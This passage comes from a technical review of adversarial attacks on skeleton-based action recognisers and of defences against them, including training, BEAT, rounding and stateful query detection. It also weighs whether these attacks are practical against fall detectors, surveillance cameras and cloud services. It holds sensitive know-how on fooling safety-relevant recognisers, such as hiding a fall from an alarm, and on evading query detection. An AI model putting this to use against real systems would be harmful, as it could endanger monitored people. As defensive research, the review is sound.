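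| Training | ST-GCN, deviation | ST-GCN, accuracy | MS-G3D, deviation | MS-G3D, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.10 | 87.2% | 0.70 | 94.4% |
| MMAT with BASAR | 2.07 | 91.2% | 4.09 | 95.9% |
| MMAT with SMART | 5.98 | 91.0% | 10.30 | 93.8% |
| Randomised smoothing | 2.80 | 90.4% | 6.90 | 93.4% |
| MART | 6.26 | 85.2% | 8.71 | 90.6% |
| TRADES | 5.25 | 85.8% | 10.43 | 90.0% |

On ST-GCN, MMAT with BASAR raised the deviation about twentyfold and accuracy by four percentage points. Training with only one kind of altered motion gave worse results. The deviation was 0.76 and accuracy 90.0% with on-manifold motions alone, compared with 1.28 and 85.5% with off-manifold motions alone. These results fit the roles Diao and colleagues expected the two kinds to play.

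The other recognisers fit less well. For MS-G3D, the article's main results list 95.9% accuracy and a deviation of 4.53, but its detailed results show that these figures come from two different models. The model with the larger deviation was trained without on-manifold motions and was no more accurate than the model from standard training. The "on-manifold" motions for MS-G3D may also not have been on the manifold, because BASAR's projection almost never produced on-manifold motions when attacking that model. For SGN, the best model was trained without off-manifold motions. Its deviation rose from 7.93 to 14.85 and its accuracy from 94.1% to 94.7%.

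MMAT with BASAR gave the least protection against BASAR of all the defences in the table, so its main advantage is accuracy. It is also slow to prepare, since attacking the roughly 1,640 training motions in HDM05 once, at four minutes per motion, would take about four and a half days on one machine.

The white-box results for this version are unreliable. ST-GCN reportedly labels 47.54% of motions correctly after 50 steps of SMART and 92.63% after 200, but a longer attack should not leave more motions correctly labelled. The second figure is probably the attack's success rate, in which case only 7.37% were still correct. MS-G3D shows the same pattern.

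### Training against ISAAC

In 2025, Cao and colleagues used adversarial training to defend ST-GCN++, an updated ST-GCN, against their own attacks. They trained one model against ISAAC-K and one against each of three versions of ISAAC-N. All three versions replace the lower body with a sitting posture. The first makes no other changes and no queries, the second then searches for further changes to the lower body, and the third searches for changes to all joints. The table shows how each attack performed before and after training, on what appear to be three-dimensional NTU 120 motions.

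| Attack | Success, before | Success, after | Queries per success, before | Queries per success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAAC-K | 98% | 90% | 30 | 38 |
| ISAAC-N, replacement only | 18% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| ISAAC-N, then lower body | 76% | 65% | 201 | 237 |
| ISAAC-N, then all joints | 98% | 86% | 63 | 79 |

The defences lowered success by 6 to 12 percentage points and, for attacks that query the model, raised the number of queries per success by 18% to 26%. Failed attacks add more to the attacker's query count. If each one uses its full budget of 2,000 queries, the average for ISAAC-K rises from 70 to 234.

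Cao and colleagues consider this protection insufficient. They made the training motions with only five gradient steps, and they suggest that these motions often stayed far from the decision boundary and so did not resemble those the full attack produces. They also don't report the trained models' accuracy on unaltered motions, so readers cannot tell how much the protection reduced it.

### Averaging several small corrections

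Adversarial training requires retraining the whole recogniser. *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2022) describes BEAT, which leaves the trained recogniser unchanged and adds small networks that correct its scores. The paper calls BEAT a "black-box defence" because the defender needs to know little about the recogniser; the term does not describe the attacks that BEAT resists.

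The design is energy-based, which means that it assigns each combination of motions and label a number called energy, with low energy for likely combinations. BEAT models an original motion x, an altered version x′ and their shared label y together:

p(x, x′, y) ∝ exp[s(x, y) + s(x′, y) − μ d(x, x′)].

Here, s is the recogniser's score for the label, μ is a weight, and d measures differences in bone length, position, velocity and acceleration. An altered motion is likely if it scores well for the original label and is similar to the original motion. BEAT draws altered motions from this distribution during training, so the defender doesn't have to choose an attack to train against.

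Many different decision boundaries fit the same training data, and if one is easy to cross near a given motion, others may compensate. The Bayesian part of BEAT therefore samples five two-layer networks instead of looking for a single best one. Each takes the recogniser's scores and adds a correction to them, and BEAT averages the five predictions.

The defence had a large effect on white-box attacks but a small one on BASAR. On NTU 60, the success rate of the white-box attack SMART after 1,000 steps fell from 99.67% to 32.31% for MS-G3D and from 100% to 40.10% for SGN, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. BASAR's position deviation on HDM05 rose from 0.77 to 0.82 for ST-GCN, from 0.67 to 0.79 for CTR-GCN, from 0.84 to 1.05 for SGN and from 0.20 to 0.28 for MS-G3D. On NTU 60, it rose by at most 0.02.

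The difference probably arises because the white-box attacks use gradients and BASAR does not. Wang and colleagues found that averaging more networks pushes the gradient towards zero, which leaves a white-box attack with little information to use. They cite the BASAR results as evidence that BEAT does more than hide gradients, but gains this small are weak evidence. BEAT's design may also limit its effect against a hard-label attack. The added networks take only the scores as input, and the motions BASAR produces lie just across the decision boundary, where the top two scores are almost equal. Any correction that restored the right label there would also change the labels of unaltered motions with the same scores.

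BEAT gave even less protection in two later tests. Cao and colleagues used ISAAC-K to attack six graph networks, and adding BEAT lowered the attack's success rate by at most one percentage point. The average number of queries usually changed by only a few, but for one network on NTU 120 it rose from 43 to 91. In 2026 Chen and colleagues added BEAT to three recognisers that learn features from unlabelled motions, and BASAR's position deviation on NTU 60 did not change for any of them.

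MMAT's four-point gain in accuracy could partly reflect a weak starting model. In the BEAT article, an ordinary ST-GCN labelled 93.22% of HDM05 motions correctly, more than the 91.2% that ST-GCN reached with MMAT, though the two articles may have cut the recordings differently.

### Rounding the coordinates

QCLR, Chen and colleagues' own defence, protects recognisers that learn from unlabelled motions. It uses quantisation, which replaces continuous values with the nearest of a limited set. It first rounds every joint coordinate to the nearest 0.1. Inside the network, it then replaces the features for body posture and for movement over time with the closest entries in two learned lists of 512 and 256 entries.

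A white-box attack could fail just because rounding has no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues therefore included BASAR, which needs no gradients, and ran it for 500 iterations on each of 1,000 motions. The table gives the position deviations on NTU 60 for each part of QCLR separately and for both together.

| Recogniser | Undefended | Features only | Rounding only | Both | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, both |
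|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkeletonCLR | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| AimCLR | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 74.3% | 73.8% |
| ActCLR | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 80.9% | 77.5% |

Rounding provides nearly all the protection against BASAR. Replacing the features helps against some white-box attacks but made SkeletonCLR and ActCLR slightly easier for BASAR to fool. The full method also nearly triples the number of parameters and triples the time needed to label a motion.

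Chen and colleagues attribute the result to rounding absorbing small changes. A coordinate that moves from 1.00 to 1.04 does still round to 1.0, but one that moves from 1.04 to 1.06 jumps from 1.0 to 1.1 after rounding. In their own tests, the white-box attack APGD-DLR could change each coordinate by at most 0.005, a twentieth of the rounding step. If positions are spread evenly, a change that small can affect the rounding of only one coordinate in ten, but the attack still succeeded on 41% to 59% of NTU 60 motions.

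With a finer rounding step of 0.01, BASAR's deviation for SkeletonCLR was still 0.32, yet APGD-DLR succeeded on 89% of motions. On the same scale, APGD-DLR's changes give a deviation below 0.01 for any sequence of 50 frames or more, so most motions still had mislabelled neighbours much closer than those BASAR found. Rounding makes the boundary jagged, and BASAR's search probably gets stuck on it. If so, QCLR belongs partly with the defences that disturb the search, and a different search might do better.

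The extra change may also be hard to see. For SkeletonCLR, position deviation quadrupled, but acceleration deviation, which viewers notice more, rose only from 0.03 to 0.04. TRADES raised acceleration deviation to 0.05 but lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

### Making the answers unreliable

A recogniser that adds fresh random noise to each input may give different labels to the same motion. The noise rarely changes the label far from the decision boundary, but it makes labels unreliable close to the boundary, where hard-label attacks make most of their queries. BASAR could accept a motion because of one wrong label and continue from a point that the recogniser normally labels correctly. One wrong label could also send a binary search into the wrong half of its range.

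Random false answers increase the number of queries needed by attacks that average many answers, but don't rule these attacks out. If each answer is false with probability p, whatever direction the attacker tests, the useful part of the average is multiplied by 1 − 2p, while the random part stays the same size. The attacker therefore needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many queries for the same accuracy, which is four times as many at p = 25% and 25 times as many at p = 40%.

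Adding noise to the answers can also make them less accurate for ordinary users, because some unaltered motions lie near the decision boundary. *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) limits this loss of accuracy by using the confidence scores to identify inputs near the boundary and adding noise only to the answers for those inputs.

Randomised smoothing usually means taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, which makes the answer steadier than a single noisy copy would and moves the boundary. Tests on skeletons mostly reveal little about the effect of unreliable answers. Diao and colleagues describe smoothing as a way of widening the training data, and they report how far BASAR moved the motions but not how many queries it used. Cao and colleagues calculated the distance within which smoothing guarantees the label, and found that at most 7% of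 ISAAC-K's results fell inside it. They point out that the guarantee doesn't cover their way of measuring distance, so the test shows that the guarantee is of little use here but not whether noise slows the search. Neither group measured how many more queries an attack needs when the answers are random.

### Looking for similar queries

Stateful detection records past queries and checks them for signs that someone is searching for an adversarial example. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) observes that attackers submit long runs of nearly identical inputs, and trains a neural network to recognise such runs.

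*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) presents a faster method that reduces each image to a fingerprint. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into overlapping pieces and computes a hash of each piece, a short code that doesn't reveal the content. A selection of these codes forms the fingerprint. Nearly identical images share many codes, so Blacklight can flag a query that shares too many with an earlier one. It compares queries across all users, because an attacker may have several accounts.

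In the 2020 tests, Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries. Detecting the Boundary Attack took longer, though still fewer than 40 queries on average, because that attack starts from a different image, much as BASAR starts from a different motion. ISAAC-K starts from the original motion, but it makes few queries and can change the motion a lot. It is unknown whether its queries would be similar enough for Blacklight to detect the attack early, because Li and colleagues tested only images and left other kinds of data to future work.

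Stateful detectors would probably raise more false alarms on motion data. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, mixed attack queries with ordinary images and stills from fixed cameras. With its default settings, the detector Blacklight caught 91% of the attack queries in their ImageNet tests but also flagged 42% of the harmless ones, mostly camera stills. When they tuned it to avoid false alarms, it caught only 54% of the attack queries. A skeleton recogniser could face the same problem. If it labels the latest ten seconds of movement once a second, consecutive inputs share nine-tenths of their frames, and a person asleep in a chair produces almost the same skeleton for hours.

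Lee and colleagues reduce false alarms by adding a second check, based on confidence scores. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of harmless stills to vary independently. On the ImageNet tests, the two checks together caught an average of 100% of attack queries and flagged 6% of harmless ones. The second check might work less well on continuous movement, because the score for "drinking" would also rise and fall smoothly as someone lifts a cup and puts it down. Lee and colleagues did not test skeleton sequences either. Earlier work had shown that attackers can defeat stateful detection based on similarity.

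## Why is repeated querying often impossible against a working system?

These defences matter only if an attacker can query the recogniser. In the experiments this is easy, because the researchers run the recogniser on their own computers and feed it recordings from a dataset. In a working system, a camera, a network connection and a company's software stand between the attacker and the recogniser. Any of them may prevent the attacker from submitting motions or reading its output.

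There appears to be no published query attack on an action recogniser in use. Diao and colleagues tested BASAR on models they had trained, and Cao and colleagues tested ISAAC-K on models they had trained or downloaded. The lack of published attacks is only weak evidence that working systems are safe, because a successful attacker would have little reason to publish and the operator might never notice the attack.

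Some of the researchers behind query attacks now describe them as impractical. In 2021, Diao and colleagues presented BASAR as proof of a real threat, but in *TASAR* (2025), Diao and colleagues write that an attacker cannot make many queries in real-world settings such as surveillance and autonomous driving. In *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition* (2023), Lu, Wang and colleagues write that tens of thousands of queries take a long time and raise suspicion. Both papers propose attacks that avoid querying, so both teams have a reason to stress that querying is impractical, and neither team tests this claim on a working system.

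### What a query attack assumes

The attacker must be able to submit joint coordinates of their choice, see the label, and repeat this as often as needed without being noticed. The table compares three kinds of system against these requirements. Products differ, so the entries describe plausible arrangements, not particular devices.

| The attacker must | Cloud service with paying customers | Surveillance camera | Fall detector in a home |
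|---|---|---|---|
| Submit chosen coordinates | Possible if the service accepts skeletons | Requires breaking into the system | Requires breaking into the system |
| See the label | Yes | Rarely, because the answer goes to the operator | Partly, as an alarm or no alarm |
| Repeat at will | Within limits on spending and speed | By performing again in view of the camera | By staging another fall |
| Stay unnoticed | Possible, unless the service uses stateful detection | Unlikely over many repetitions | Unlikely, because alarms bring help |

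An untargeted attacker can learn what they need from whether each query sets off a fall detector's alarm, but the alarm also alerts the carer. BASAR adjusts its step size so that about half of its exploration steps still get the correct label. If the correct label is "falling", every step that gets this label sets off the alarm. BASAR averages 7,337 queries against ST-GCN on NTU 60, which would mean roughly 3,000 alarms.

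The attacker could avoid this by buying the same product. If the recogniser runs on the device, they can open it and query it with coordinates at home for as long as they like. An altered motion that fools their device should also fool the victim's if both run the same software. If the device sends its data to the manufacturer's server, the manufacturer can still limit or monitor the queries.

Timing remains a problem even with private access. BASAR and ISAAC-K compute a separate alteration for each recording, but nobody knows in advance exactly how a person will fall, and an alteration that hides one fall may not hide the next.

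The attacker also can't be sure where a clip begins. In the experiments, each recording usually contains one action and the recogniser receives it whole. A working system has to cut a continuous stream into clips, and an attacker who misjudges where a clip begins prepares a different input from the one the recogniser receives. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing long recordings into segments and choosing the important joints separately in each, but the attacker would still not know where the system makes its cuts.

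### What queries to a cloud service cost

A cloud service that accepts skeletons from its customers comes closest to the experimental setting. The main obstacles there are money and speed. Cao and colleagues write that many queries make an attack expensive, but they give no prices. They allow 2,000 queries per motion to imitate the restrictions of commercial systems, but they don't name a service with this limit.

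Suppose a service charges one cent per query and answers one query per second. BASAR's 7,337 queries would cost about $73 and take about two hours. ISAAC-K needs an average of 20 queries for a successful attack on the same type of recogniser, which would cost 20 cents and take 20 seconds, although it allows a much larger change to the motion. At these rates, price would hardly discourage someone who wants to alter a single important recording.

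Attacking all 1,200 of the NTU 60 motions in the BASAR experiments would take 8.8 million queries. At one cent and one second per query, that would cost $88,000 and last 102 days, which would discourage large-scale testing. A daily limit would slow an individual attack but might not stop it. At 2,000 queries a day, the average BASAR attack would take four days.

The input format may be a greater obstacle than the price. Cao and colleagues mention the Kinect SDK and Amazon Rekognition as examples of interfaces that return results to a client, but attacked neither. If a service accepts only video, the attacker has to change pixels and hope that the pose estimator produces the desired joints. Mroczek and Kepski allowed up to 902 queries per frame for this approach.

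### Performing the queries in front of a camera

An attacker who cannot access the data could try to perform each trial motion. If each motion lasts three seconds, 20 of them would take one minute, 7,337 would take about 6.1 hours, and the 15,724 queries of the average targeted BASAR attack on ST-GCN with NTU 60 would take 13.1 hours. Taking another three seconds to return to the starting position after each motion would double these times.

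These times would require a person to reproduce the motions exactly, which is impossible. Suppose a binary search begins with two motions whose wrist positions are 50 centimetres apart. After six halvings, the gap is 0.8 centimetres, probably less than the variation between two attempts at the same gesture. After 17 halvings, about as many as the first search in RayS requires, the gap is 0.004 millimetres. Errors in the camera's joint tracking would hide such differences even if the performer could produce them.

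BASAR's random exploration is even harder to perform. If the current motion differs from the original by an average of 10 centimetres per coordinate, a step with λ = 0.1 shifts each coordinate by about one centimetre, independently in every frame. At 30 frames a second, this typically changes a joint's acceleration along each axis by about 22 metres per second squared, more than twice the acceleration of gravity. The performer would have to shake every limb this violently and follow a new pattern exactly for each query.

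Even when an attack's final motion is humanly possible, a person may be unable to perform the queries that led to it. BASAR repairs the skeleton only occasionally, so most of its queries contain motions that no human body could make. ISAAC-K repairs every trial motion but still allows small changes in bone length, which a person cannot reproduce.

The attacker could instead find the altered motion on a computer and perform only the final version. In 2021, Diao and colleagues called BASAR's on-manifold motions "implementable". In their later journal article, they wrote more cautiously that people could perform these motions in theory, but that using BASAR against a real system depends on how that system is set up. They did not ask anyone to perform the motions.

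Physically performing a motion found by BASAR would be unreliable because the search moves it as close as possible to the decision boundary. Where the boundary is flat, about half of all small random errors in the performance would restore the correct label. An attacker who plans to perform the motion needs one well inside the wrong-label region, which usually requires a larger and more visible change.

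### Intercepting the data

Cao and colleagues answer the objection about access by noting that many operators outsource data storage and recognition, so an attacker might intercept the skeleton at the cloud server and substitute an altered version. They designed ISAAC-K for this scenario and ISAAC-N for a second one, in which the person under observation changes posture to confuse the recogniser.

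The experiments show that both attacks can change the labels that models running in a laboratory give to dataset skeletons. The rest of the scenario is assumed: an attacker can break into the connection or the server, see the returned labels and make up to 2,000 queries, and a person can perform the new postures well enough to have the same effect.

An interceptor also has to work fast. If each query takes a tenth of a second, 20 queries delay the data by two seconds, which an operator might overlook. BASAR's 7,337 queries would take 12 minutes, and a fall detector should have raised the alarm long before then. An attacker who can alter stored recordings before the system analyses them has more time.

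It is unclear why someone with this much access would need an adversarial motion. Without making any queries, they could replace the fall with an ordinary recording of a person sitting, or change the label on its way back to the client. An adversarial motion also has a disadvantage, because anyone who looks at the skeleton will still see a fall.

A slightly altered skeleton recording has the advantage of still matching the original video. An operator who compares the skeleton with the video but relies on the recogniser to raise the alarm would notice a substituted recording but might miss a slightly altered one. The interception scenario is most convincing for systems that work this way, but Cao and colleagues do not give an example of one.

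### Attacks that make no queries

Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid querying. SMART was designed as a white-box attack, but it can also use a surrogate model to alter a motion, which is then used against another recogniser. TASAR is a transfer attack designed for skeleton data. Lu and colleagues' hard no-box attack works without labels or the recogniser's training data. The simplest version of ISAAC-N only replaces the lower body.

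The table shows what each attack needs and what it achieves. The percentages come from different experiments with different limits on how much the attack could change the input, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Success with any wrong label | Success with a chosen label | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, transferred to MS-G3D on NTU 60 | Labelled motions and a surrogate | 3.08% or 99.33%, depending on the surrogate | 0.00% or 1.16% | Varies with the surrogate |
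| Hard no-box attack, best version, NTU 60 | Unlabelled motions | 11.6–38.8% | No targeted version | Far larger changes than SMART's |
| TASAR, NTU 60 | Labelled motions and a surrogate | 32.7–46.4% on average | 6.8–9.3% on average | Changes of at most 0.01 per coordinate |
| ISAAC-N, replacement only, NTU 120 | Another lower-body posture | 5–37% | 0–14% for "sit" | Obvious change of posture |

### How much depends on the surrogate

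In 2021 Diao and colleagues used SMART to alter motions on two surrogates: HRNN, a recurrent network, and 2s-AGCN, a graph network. They then tested the altered motions on three other recognisers. These are the success rates for untargeted attacks:

| Attacked recogniser | HDM05, from HRNN | HDM05, from 2s-AGCN | NTU 60, from HRNN | NTU 60, from 2s-AGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 66.87% | 86.10% | 89.25% | 12.88% |
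| MS-G3D | 86.88% | 88.73% | 99.33% | 3.08% |
| SGN | 89.25% | 0.41% | 98.25% | 97.75% |

An attacker would have struggled to predict these results. MS-G3D is a graph network, yet on NTU 60 motions computed on the recurrent surrogate fooled it almost every time, while those computed on the graph surrogate almost never did. Success on one dataset also didn't predict success on the other. Motions computed on 2s-AGCN fooled SGN 0.41% of the time on HDM05 and 97.75% on NTU 60.

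HRNN's high rates may come partly from larger changes, since viewers of HDM05 motions noticed SMART's alterations far more often for HRNN than for 2s-AGCN. But larger changes cannot fully explain the rates, because the 2s-AGCN motions, whose alterations were less visible, did at least as well as HRNN's against ST-GCN and MS-G3D on that dataset.

Small differences between surrogates can also change how often an attack transfers. Lu and colleagues tested SMART on NTU 60 with changes of at most 0.01 per coordinate. Its motions transferred from 2s-AGCN to MS-G3D only 2.58% of the time, compared with 35.23% when the surrogate was a version of 2s-AGCN that takes only joint positions as input.

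Transfer gives the attacker little control over the label. When Diao and colleagues aimed for a particular wrong label on NTU 60, SMART succeeded at most 2.27% of the time. Transferred motions often received a different wrong label than they had on the surrogate. An attacker trying to pass off a fall as a harmless gesture might therefore produce a label that still causes alarm.

Training the surrogate to imitate the attacked recogniser might help, but this requires querying the recogniser beforehand. Diao and colleagues tested MTS, a method for general time series that works this way. It produced the chosen label on 2% to 3% of HDM05 motions and 0% to 13% of NTU 60 motions, depending on the recogniser.

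### Attacking without labels

Lu and colleagues studied what an attacker could do with only unlabelled skeleton sequences. They first trained an encoder, a network that turns each motion into a list of features. They made two altered copies of each motion, for example by rotating the body or cropping the recording in time, and trained the encoder to give the two copies similar features and other motions different ones. Motions of the same action then tended to have similar features, even though the encoder never received labels.

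The attacker next sorts the features into 120 clusters and discards the ten clusters closest to the original motion, since these may contain the same action. The centres of the other 110 serve as directions in which to push the motion. If f is the encoder, s̃ the original motion, s the altered one and s̃ⱼ the j-th remaining centre, the attack increases

L = −log { exp[sim(f(s), f(s̃))] / Σⱼ exp[sim(f(s), f(s̃ⱼ))] },

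where sim is cosine similarity. L rises as the altered motion becomes less similar to the original and more similar to the distant clusters. The attacker can compute the gradient exactly, because the encoder is their own.

An ordinary gradient treats every frame as independent, which can push neighbouring frames in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues therefore fit a simple model of the movement,

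Sₜ = Aₜ Sₜ₋₁ + Bₜ + noise,

where Sₜ is the pose in frame t. They then replace the gradient for frame t − 1 with

∂L/∂Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ ∂L/∂Sₜ.

For example, suppose a coordinate has a gradient of −1 in one frame and +2 in the next, and A is 0.9. The ordinary method moves the coordinate down and then up. The adjusted gradient for the earlier frame is −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, so the coordinate moves up in that frame too. A second version uses two previous frames, which lets the model represent acceleration.

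With a limit of 0.01 on NTU 60, the adjustment raised the share of labels changed from 30.68% to 36.58% on the joint-only version of 2s-AGCN, and from 11.11% to 11.56% on ST-GCN. Both comparisons use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The joint-only network may have been easy to attack because its design resembles the encoder's.

The attack depends more on the recogniser's data than its name suggests. Lu and colleagues trained the encoder on the dataset's unlabelled test recordings and took the motions to attack from the same collection. A real attacker would need many skeletons in a similar format, preferably from similar cameras. Results also varied between datasets. The best version changed 38.81% of SGN's labels on NTU 60 but at most 3.59% on HDM05.

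Without a label, the attacker also doesn't know when to stop. Lu and colleagues ran every attack for 400 iterations. On a measure that adds up changes in position, bone length and acceleration, the best version scored 90.93 on NTU 60, while SMART's usual white-box version scored between 1.13 and 2.39 on three recognisers. SMART can check whether it has succeeded, which probably explains much of the difference. Cao and colleagues consider the hard no-box attack's success rates too low for it to be effective.

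### Making transfer more reliable

In their 2025 ICLR paper on TASAR, Diao and colleagues attribute poor transfer to the sharp peaks and valleys of a skeleton recogniser's loss. If the surrogate's loss changes abruptly, shifting the input in a direction that fools the surrogate may not fool a slightly different model. Their plots show that CTR-GCN has a smoother loss than ST-GCN, and CTR-GCN was also the better surrogate.

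TASAR leaves the surrogate f unchanged and adds a small network g that corrects its scores:

scores = f(x) + g(f(x)).

Diao and colleagues train three versions of g so that each still works when noise disturbs its parameters. During the attack, they make 20 noisy copies of each version and add up the gradients from all 60. A direction that works on many of these models has a better chance of working on an unknown recogniser. The method adds only 0.012 million parameters to an MS-G3D surrogate that has 12.78 million.

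TASAR also uses the motion-adjusted gradients of Lu and colleagues, which combine position, velocity and acceleration. It is hard to tell from the published tables how much these gradients contribute. One set of results is meant to leave them out, but five of its success rates are identical to those for the full method.

Across four surrogates, two datasets and all the other recognisers, TASAR's average success rate was 35.5%, so an attacker with only one chance would still fail nearly two times out of three. SMART averaged 12.1%, and MIG, the best of the image attacks tested, averaged 27.4%. Each method ran for 200 iterations and could change a coordinate by at most 0.01.

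TASAR's individual success rates ranged from 15% to 67%, though Diao and colleagues describe its transfer as consistent across surrogates and targets. With ST-GCN as the surrogate on NTU 120, TASAR averaged 20.46%, slightly less than the 21.05% for MI-FGSM, an older image attack. On NTU 60, the transformer SkateFormer was harder to fool than most graph networks, with TASAR succeeding on 17% to 24% of motions.

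Making a recogniser output a chosen wrong label remained difficult even with complete access to the model. TASAR succeeded on only 22.73% of motions when it attacked CTR-GCN directly, and on an average of 8.71% when it transferred motions from CTR-GCN to other recognisers.

Some defences also work better against TASAR than against query attacks. In tests on HDM05 and NTU 60, TASAR fooled recognisers trained with TRADES on only 3% to 20% of motions. Adding BEAT helped less, lowering the transfer rate on NTU 60 by 1 to 12 percentage points in the four pairs of models with different architectures.

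In one 2026 test of their diffusion-based attack, Chang and colleagues ran the whole procedure without the recogniser and checked the label only at the end. This takes one query per motion and no surrogate, but the attacker still needs labelled recordings.

A few checks of this kind could make transfer much more useful. If four candidate motions each had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 82% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because a motion that resists one transfer attack may resist the others too. The attacker would also have to see the labels to know which candidate had worked.

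### Changing the lower body

To test ISAAC-N, Cao and colleagues took 500 motions from NTU 120 and replaced the lower body in each with one that was sitting, crouching, kneeling or half-kneeling. They then lined up the two halves of the body and rescaled the result.

This simplest version needs no queries, surrogate or training data. Each posture changed about 20% to 21% of labels, averaged over six graph networks. The recogniser mattered far more than the posture. The postures changed 33% to 37% of labels on MS-G3D but only 5% to 7% on ST-GCN, and results for the four postures differed by at most four percentage points on the same recogniser.

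The recognisers' ordinary errors probably do not inflate these figures. ST-GCN mislabelled 17.9% of unaltered test motions, so counting those errors should have put the success rate against it well above 7%. Cao and colleagues therefore seem to have counted an attack as successful only when it changed a correct label.

Querying greatly improves the attack. When Cao and colleagues also searched for small changes to all joints, success rose to 97% or more on every recogniser, with averages of 35 to 73 queries per successful attack. An attacker who can only change posture succeeds much less often.

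Of the attacks that need no queries, posture replacement is the easiest to imagine a person performing, since kneeling takes no special precision. But Cao and colleagues combined recorded body parts on a computer instead of filming anyone. A person who kneels while drinking also shifts their balance and moves their upper body differently, which could make the recogniser more or less likely to err.

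The method may help someone disguise what they are doing with their hands, but it is also a poor way to hide the emergencies that Cao and colleagues use to motivate their work. NTU 120 consists mostly of upper-body actions, for which the legs are irrelevant. A fall involves the legs, so replacing them with a sitting posture removes much of what makes the movement a fall.

A surveillance system may also label the same action several times. If each label had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, three labels would all be wrong only 0.8% of the time. Consecutive clips are similar, so their errors would tend to occur together and the true figure would be higher. Without seeing the labels, the person in front of the camera could not tell whether to keep kneeling or try another posture.
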